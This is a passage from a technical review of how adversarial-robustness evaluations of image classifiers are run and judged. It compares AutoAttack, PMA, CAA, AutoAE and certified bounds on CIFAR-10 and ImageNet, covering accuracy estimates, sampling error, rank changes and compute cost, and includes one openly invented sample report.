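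That last test can't show how much the attack overestimates robustness within the real budget. It gave a warning for all six robust models on which Pintor and colleagues tried APGD. For one of them, a detector by Stutz and others, APGD left accuracy at 90% with both CE and DLR, but the search by Yao and colleagues reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same defence to 26.87%. For another, Carmon2019, many different losses and schedules give figures close to 60%. Both warnings justified a closer look, but of these two models, APGD's figure was far too high only for the detector.

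Carlini and colleagues recommend several simpler tests:

- Double the number of steps. If this breaks many more images, the first run was too short.
- Raise the budget. The attack's success rate should never fall.
- Compare gradient-based and gradient-free attacks image by image. Gradient-free attacks have less information, so they should rarely succeed where the others fail.

AutoAttack makes the third comparison easy because it runs Square Attack last, on only the images that the gradient-based attacks failed to break. RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack alone lowers robust accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks do. But the absence of a flag proves little, since Square Attack may need more queries and gradient-free attacks tend to do badly on randomised models.

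Lucas and colleagues offer a more exhaustive comparison for deterministic models. They take slices of one to six dimensions through the space around an image, test a grid of points in each slice, and run PGD in the same slices. On an undefended model, PGD with ten restarts found every image that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's defence, one PGD run found 63% of such images, 20 runs found 91%, and the grid found 95%. The defence had made the gradient less effective at finding adversarial examples that still existed.

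Evaluators can also test the attack on a model with a known weakness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) deliberately makes the classifier vulnerable near each test image, then records how often the attack finds an adversarial example. Random sampling with about the same number of queries shows how hard the task is. If the attack fails on the modified model, its failure on the original model is little evidence that the original is robust.

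### What a certified lower bound adds

All these tests check for known faults, so passing them doesn't show how much further a better attack might lower the measured robust accuracy. A certified lower bound can limit that amount. It comes from proving, for particular images, that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's correct prediction.

With both kinds of evidence, the evaluator can sort the test images into three groups: those the model gets wrong (unmodified or under attack), those with a proof of robustness, and those that are undecided. A new loss can lower the measured robust accuracy only by breaking undecided images. One RobustBench model has bounds of 32.24% and 32.64% on its robust accuracy. This leaves 40 of 10,000 images undecided, so no new attack can lower the measured value by more than 0.4 points. If an attack seems to break a certified image, either the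 proof or the attack contains an error.

The proof and the attack must concern the same model, images and budget. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee requires the noise to be random, and Lucas and colleagues note that fixing the seed removes the guarantee. For most models that weren't designed for certification, the proven bound is so low that nearly all the images that survive the attack remain undecided. The true robust accuracy could then be anywhere in a wide range, even if every attack gives the same result.

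### A sample report

Carlini and colleagues recommend a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks over a long list of similar ones. The example below uses invented figures for 1,000 images, 920 of which the model classifies correctly without an attack. "Broken by this attack alone" means that no other attack in the table broke the image. To get these counts, the evaluator has to run every attack on all 920 images, whereas AutoAttack skips images that an earlier attack has already broken.

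| Attack and loss | Steps | Runs per image | Images broken | Robust accuracy | Broken by this attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, CE | 100 | 5 restarts | 290 | 63.0% | 1 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 100 | 9 targets | 322 | 59.8% | 5 |
| APGD, searched loss | 100 | 5 restarts | 318 | 60.2% | 3 |
| Square Attack, margin | 5,000 queries | 1 | 240 | 68.0% | 0 |
| All four combined | | | 330 | 59.0% | |

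The last column doesn't show how many images the evaluator would lose by dropping two attacks at once. Here CE and the searched loss both broke the same four more images, which targeted DLR and Square Attack missed. Those four aren't in either attack's count, so dropping both attacks would lose eight images, although their counts add up to four.

The rest of the report gives the information a reader needs to repeat the evaluation and judge its limits.

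| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Deterministic, 92.0% accuracy on unaltered images |
| Images and budget | First 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
| Search cost | 100 candidate losses, 10 steps each on 1,000 training images: 1 million gradient evaluations |
| Attack cost | 1,900 gradient evaluations and 5,000 Square Attack queries for each of 920 images |
| Image checks | All 330 saved images are within the budget and pixel range, and fool the original model |
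| Failure checks | Doubling the steps broke no further images; an attack without a budget broke all 920 |
| Published files | Code with library versions, settings and random seeds; model weights; the 330 adversarial images |
| Certified images | 120, or 12.0% |
| Undecided images | 470 |
| Robust accuracy on these images | Between 12.0% and 59.0% |

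## Judging how far the estimate falls and what it costs

A good attack can lower the estimate of a model's robust accuracy by 30 points or by 0.1, depending on the figure it is compared with. Researchers compare AutoAttack with the figures published in defence papers, an ensemble with a single loss, a searched attack with AutoAttack, and an attack fitted to one defence with a general attack. These comparisons measure different things, so their results shouldn't be pooled.

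### Published figures against AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from defence papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The accuracy fell by more than 10 points on 13 models and by more than 30 on eight. Croce and Hein count two exceptions in their introduction, but their tables contain only one, a model by Qin and others. Its designers measured a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images. The designers used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient evaluations per image.

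The median fall across the 49 models was 3.9 points and the mean was 10.6, so most papers had overestimated robustness modestly, but a minority had overestimated it by much more. These large errors also changed the ranking of the defences. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, adversarial interpolation training had the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7%, but ranked 17th under AutoAttack, with 36.45%. The model with the second-highest published figure, 66.9%, fell to 22nd.

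Some of the smaller falls may have other causes. Some papers tested only a subset of the images, and a figure based on 1,000 images has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Croce and Hein also had to retrain a few models using the designers' code, including the one with the largest fall, from 64.25% to zero. Neither problem could explain 13 falls of more than 10 points.

Much of the improvement came from the choice of loss and targets. APGD with CE alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for only 21 of the 49 models, while APGD with targeted DLR did so for 45. So for more than half of the models, a good search with CE would not have revealed the error.

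Papers still report robustness measured with weaker attacks. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) cite Croce and Hein's counts as evidence of inflated robustness, but test their own defence with FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.20. They describe this result as empirical, and AutoAttack might well lower the accuracy.

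### One loss against an ensemble

An ensemble's gain over a single loss depends mostly on which loss it is compared with. On Croce and Hein's 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, APGD with CE gave robust accuracies a median of 2.95 points higher than AutoAttack's, and more than 10 points higher on seven models. For APGD with targeted DLR, the median gap was 0.03 points and the largest was 4.26. That attack runs nine times per image, so its advantage over CE comes from extra search as well as the different loss.

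The typical error from using CE has hardly changed since. Xie and colleagues tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and PGD with CE put robust accuracy a median of 2.9 points above AutoAttack's estimate, and at most 6.9 points above it. This group has no gaps of 30 points or more, partly because a defence that resists only CE doesn't reach RobustBench's top ten.

### Two models under seven attacks

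The fairest way to compare attacks from different papers is on identical models. Croce and Hein report results for Carmon2019 and Engstrom2019, as do Xia and colleagues, and both groups give the models' accuracy on unaltered images as 89.69% and 87.03%, respectively. Mao and colleagues almost certainly tested the same two models under other names, because their figures for both AutoAttack and FAB match Croce and Hein's to the second decimal.

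The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. ODI-PGD begins each restart by pushing the logits in a random direction. CAA (Composite Adversarial Attack) is the chain of attacks found by search.

| Attack | Steps and restarts per image | Carmon2019 | Engstrom2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with CE | 100 steps | 61.85 | 51.77 |
| Best searched formula | 100 steps | 59.80 | 50.07 |
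| ODI-PGD | 20 restarts of 160 steps | 59.61 | 49.37 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 59.54 | 49.32 |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries | 59.53 | 49.25 |
| CAA, general policy | 800 gradient evaluations | 59.45 | 49.18 |
| CAA, policy searched on the model | Not stated | 59.38 | 49.18 |

Xia and colleagues ran five formulas with both PGD and APGD, and the "best searched formula" is the lowest of those ten results. They don't state how many restarts they used. The two CAA figures for Engstrom2019 are equal because Mao and colleagues found their general policy by searching on that model.

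Robust accuracy falls by 2.47 points on Carmon2019 and 2.59 on Engstrom2019 from the top of the table to the bottom. Replacing CE with a searched formula adds no steps and accounts for 83% of the fall on the first model and 66% on the second. Going from AutoAttack to CAA accounts for 6% and 3%, respectively.

Restarts alone can change the estimate by more than the difference between AutoAttack and CAA. On Carmon2019, Croce and Hein measured 61.74% robust accuracy for APGD with CE using one run of 100 steps, and 61.47% using five restarts. Mao and colleagues list 61.29% for APGD with ten restarts, apparently also with CE. This range of 0.45 points is three times the gap between AutoAttack and the best CAA result.

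### The larger gain on ImageNet

Mao and colleagues report bigger improvements on ImageNet. On an adversarially trained model with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.03% under AutoAttack, 38.30% under CAA's general policy and 38.21% after a search on the model itself. On a defence called feature denoising, the corresponding figures were 21.54%, 19.41% and 19.27%. Mao and colleagues suggest that a task with more classes and larger images leaves more room for a better attack strategy.

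That is plausible, since AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only nine of the 999 wrong classes. But Mao and colleagues say they evaluated 1,000 ImageNet images, and every accuracy measured on 1,000 images is a multiple of 0.1%, so neither 40.03% nor 38.21% is possible. Either the number of images or the way they calculated the results must differ from their description.

Later results on ImageNet leave it unclear how much further the estimate can fall. AutoAE gained up to 1.44 points on five models. On 11 other models, a two-attack ensemble tested by Xie and colleagues gave figures 0.03 to 0.09 points below AutoAttack's. Their ensemble includes the same targeted APGD attack as AutoAttack, also with nine targets, so it may miss the same images. The gain of 1.73 points shouldn't be taken as typical until someone repeats it on a stated set of images.

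### What a difference of five images means

On 10,000 test images, 0.05 percentage points is five images. If the images are a random sample, a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For AutoAttack's 59.53% robust accuracy on Carmon2019, the standard error is 0.49 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 58.6% to 60.5%. The interval accounts for variation between random samples of images, but not for adversarial examples the attack fails to find. Missed examples can only raise the measured accuracy.

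A gain of 0.05 points can be meaningful even though it is a tenth of this standard error. Both attacks ran on the same model and images, so the five extra adversarial examples prove that the old figure was too high for those images. Sampling error matters when an evaluator wants to know whether the new attack would also do better on other images.

To answer that, the evaluator needs to know how many images only one of the two attacks breaks. Let $b$ be the number that only the new attack breaks and $c$ the number that only the old one breaks. The difference in robust accuracy is $(b-c)/n$. When $b$ and $c$ are small compared with $n$, its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Two invented cases with 10,000 images show why the difference alone isn't enough.

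| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken only by the new attack | 5 | 105 |
| Broken only by the old attack | 0 | 100 |
| New attack's lead, in points | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard error of the lead | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Gain from adding the new attack to the old one | 0.05 | 1.05 |

In the first case, the new attack is probably slightly stronger in general. In the second, either attack could do better on a new sample, but running both would lower the estimate by more than a point. If a paper gives only the two accuracies, readers can't tell which case applies.

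Two runs of the same attack rarely break exactly the same images, which adds a second source of noise. Xie and colleagues' AutoAttack figures for three of the same models differ by 0.01 to 0.04 points from those Liu and colleagues took from RobustBench. A lead of 0.02 points in a single run is therefore not good evidence that one attack is stronger than another, even on the images tested.

### Is one better attack enough?

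If most of the gain comes from replacing CE, a single well-designed attack might make large ensembles unnecessary. Xie and colleagues make the strongest case for this with their probability margin attack, or PMA. It maximises the same margin on probabilities as GAMA:

$$L = p_{\max} - p_y,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the strongest wrong class. Because $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, the gradient is

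$$\nabla L = p_y \nabla \mathrm{CE} + p_{\max} \nabla \log p_{\max}.$$

The first term lowers the probability of the true class, and the second raises that of its strongest rival. At the class boundary, $p_y$ and $p_{\max}$ are equal, so the gradient is proportional to that of the ordinary margin, $z_{\max} - z_y$. Further away, the other classes also affect the gradient. For the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, where the first class is the true one, 87% of the upward push on the logits goes to the strongest rival, compared with 67% for CE. For the logits 1.5, 1.4, 0 and −1, the share is 99%, compared with 75% for CE.

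Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With either plain PGD or APGD, it gave lower robust accuracy than CE, DLR and the logit margin on every model. Its lead over the best of those three was largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points with APGD.

The complete attack also uses the two-stage schedule from margin decomposition, with 25 of its 100 steps in the first stage. Replacing plain PGD with this schedule, which has its own step sizes, while keeping the same loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.78 points on average on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on ImageNet. The loss contributed more than the schedule on ImageNet but less on CIFAR-10, where it lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.25 points more than the best alternative loss in plain PGD.

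With 100 steps and no repeated restarts, PMA came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models. The average gap was 0.12 points, and PMA was slightly ahead on two CIFAR-10 models. PMA took 3% of AutoAttack's running time.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding one more attack, APGD with targeted DLR, to PMA. The combination, PMA+, gave a lower estimate than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in 25% of the time. They also built an ensemble of 17 attacks for the ten CIFAR-10 models, adding the attacks one at a time.

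Three of those ten models also appear in Liu and colleagues' tests of AutoAE, with the same accuracy on unaltered images. The table compares the methods on these three models. The AutoAttack column shows the RobustBench figures, and a dash means Liu and colleagues list no CAA result.

| Model | AutoAttack | CAA | AutoAE | PMA | PMA+ | 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi2021, WRN-70-16 | 66.58 | – | 66.53 | 66.80 | 66.57 | 66.52 |
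| Gowal2020, WRN-70-16 | 65.88 | 65.87 | 65.83 | 65.95 | 65.86 | 65.82 |
| Rebuffi2021, WRN-106-16 | 64.64 | – | 64.58 | 64.69 | 64.60 | 64.52 |

AutoAE's four attacks, with one restart each and at most 1,000 steps in total, did almost as well as the 17. The gap was one image in 10,000 on the first two models and six on the third. AutoAE had chosen these attacks on an older and weaker model, so this is good evidence that they also work on ordinary robust models.

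PMA also compares well with maximising many losses together. MOS-Attack, using eight losses and five copies of each image, reduced the accuracy of the two WRN-70-16 models in the table to 66.90% and 66.08%. PMA reduced both further, with 100 gradient evaluations per image instead of 250.

### Other single attacks

Xie and colleagues also tested MIFPE, Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy, which was designed to reduce floating-point error. On average across the ten CIFAR-10 models, plain PGD with this loss gave robust accuracy estimates 2.87 points lower than with ordinary CE and only 0.27 points above AutoAttack's. This simple change to CE therefore lowers the estimate by most of the amount that AutoAttack does.

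On ImageNet, MIFPE with PGD came within 0.53 points of AutoAttack on ten of the 11 models. On the remaining model, a defence labelled Mixing, MIFPE gave a robust accuracy of 62.53%, while AutoAttack gave 58.31%. PMA came much closer to AutoAttack on that model, at 58.65%. Without a second attack, an evaluator would have no way to notice that a loss that works on ten models is four points off on another.

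PMA could fail in the same way on a model with extreme logits. For the earlier classifier with logits 140, 20, −10 and −30, PMA's gradient rounds to zero, as the CE gradient does. All 29 of Xie and colleagues' models were trained on adversarial examples, and none seems to have this problem, so their results don't show how well PMA would work on a model that does.

Robey and colleagues proved that the margin has no surrogate gap and used this result to develop an attack called BETA (best targeted attack). BETA searches separately for each wrong class, as MultiTargeted does, and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Although it is called a single attack, it needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10.

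Adding more attacks quickly brings diminishing returns on most models. After the first four attacks in the 17-attack ensemble, the other 13 lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, and by 0.57 points on the tenth, another Mixing defence. All 17 attacks rely on gradients, so even this ensemble can't replace the gradient-free Square Attack.

### Do small gains change the ranking?

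An attack that lowers every model's estimate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the higher one's estimate drops more than the lower one's, and the difference between the drops is larger than the original gap between them.

Xie and colleagues' results show how often this happens. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of the ten models, which were the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench when the team chose them for its 2024 paper.

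| Rank under AutoAttack | Model | AutoAttack | 17 attacks | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RaWRN-70-16 | 71.10 | 71.00 | 1 |
| 2 | WRN-70-16, 93.25% clean | 70.70 | 70.56 | 2 |
| 3 | Mixing | 68.06 | 67.07 | 5 |
| 4 | WRN-28-10, 92.16% clean | 67.75 | 67.57 | 3 |
| 5 | WRN-28-10, 92.44% clean | 67.31 | 67.20 | 4 |
| 6 | Rebuffi2021, WRN-70-16 | 66.59 | 66.52 | 6 |
| 7 | WRN-70-16, 88.74% clean | 66.14 | 66.04 | 7 |
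| 8 | Gowal2020, WRN-70-16 | 65.89 | 65.82 | 8 |
| 9 | WRN-A4 | 65.78 | 65.68 | 9 |
| 10 | Rebuffi2021, WRN-106-16 | 64.68 | 64.52 | 10 |

The 17 attacks lowered nine of the figures by 0.07 to 0.18 points without changing the order of those nine models. Mixing's figure fell by 0.99 points, and the model dropped two places. PMA and PMA+ changed no ranks. AutoAE also left the order of the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in Liu and colleagues' 2022 list unchanged, although two of them were only three images apart under AutoAttack.

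So the average gain of a new attack is a poor guide to changes in the ranking, which depend on whether one model loses far more accuracy than its neighbours. Such a model deserves a closer look, since the standard attacks may have overestimated its robustness for a reason that would also affect further attacks of the same kind.

Some of these ranks mean little. The models in eighth and ninth place are 0.11 points apart under AutoAttack, or 11 images. Even if the attack fools exactly one of the two models on only 200 of the 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 points, more than the gap between them. A new set of test images could easily reverse their order under the same attack.

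More images would reduce the sampling error. At a robust accuracy near 50%, a million images would bring it down to 0.05 points. Xie and colleagues assembled a set of that size, CC1M, from a public collection of about three million captioned web images. They removed placeholders for missing images and icons without meaningful content, then kept the million most typical images, as measured from each image's representation in another network. They report a significant gap between the robustness of ImageNet models on this set and on the usual ImageNet test images. A small sampling error applies only to images from the same source, so a precise estimate from CC1M may not hold for the ImageNet test images.

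### General attacks against fitted ones

The differences become large again when the defence is unusual. Adaptive AutoAttack beat AutoAttack by up to 50.8 points on such defences, although the two performed almost equally well on ordinary robust models.

The defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, which makes the classifier discontinuous, shows how far an estimate can fall in stages.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
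|---|---|
| Original paper | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with ten restarts and twice the queries, on 500 images | 8.0% |
| Attack designed by Tramèr and colleagues | 0.16% |

The last figure is for an adversarially trained version of the defence and may come from a different trained network, so it is only roughly comparable with the figure before it. Still, AutoAttack had already lowered the published figure by 33.9 points, and a reader could easily have taken what remained as real robustness.

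The fitted attack also used two million gradient evaluations per image, about a thousand times as many as AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack with enough restarts to match that computation probably wouldn't have worked as well, because most of its attacks would still have followed the same misleading gradients.

### Counting the cost

Mao and colleagues describe CAA as six times faster than AutoAttack, counting 800 gradient evaluations per image for CAA and 4,850 for AutoAttack. But AutoAttack uses only 1,900 gradient steps, which is 2.4 times as many as CAA. The actual time saving differs from both ratios, since it depends on how long the queries take and how many images the attacks break early.

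Carmon2019 correctly classifies 8,969 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, so one 100-step run on those images takes about 0.9 million gradient steps. About 6,000 are still classified correctly after every attack, so the full AutoAttack takes roughly 12 million gradient steps and 30 million queries.

One run with the best searched formula leaves robust accuracy at 59.80%, and AutoAttack leaves it at 59.53%. Breaking the extra 27 images takes about 400,000 gradient steps per image, not counting the queries. That much computation isn't worthwhile for a developer comparing dozens of versions of a model, but it may be for a final published figure, mainly because AutoAttack also guards against failures that the single run wouldn't reveal.

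These figures exclude the computation used for search. CAA's search took three GPU-days, and one AutoLoss-AR search for a new formula takes more than four times as many gradient steps as AutoAttack's full evaluation of Carmon2019. PMA needs no search, and an evaluator who reuses a published formula, policy or ensemble doesn't need one either.

If a search costs $S$, the general attack costs $A$ per evaluation and the attack found by the search costs $B$, the search saves time overall once the number of evaluations exceeds

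$$\frac{S}{A-B}.$$

Adaptive AutoAttack's search on the top RobustBench model took 761 minutes. The attack it found runs in 226 minutes, compared with 818 without a search, so searching saves time overall from the second evaluation onward (761/(818 − 226) ≈ 1.3). This assumes that the attack stays as strong when the developer changes the model. If each new version needs its own search, every evaluation takes 987 minutes instead of 818, and the only reason to search is to get a lower estimate.
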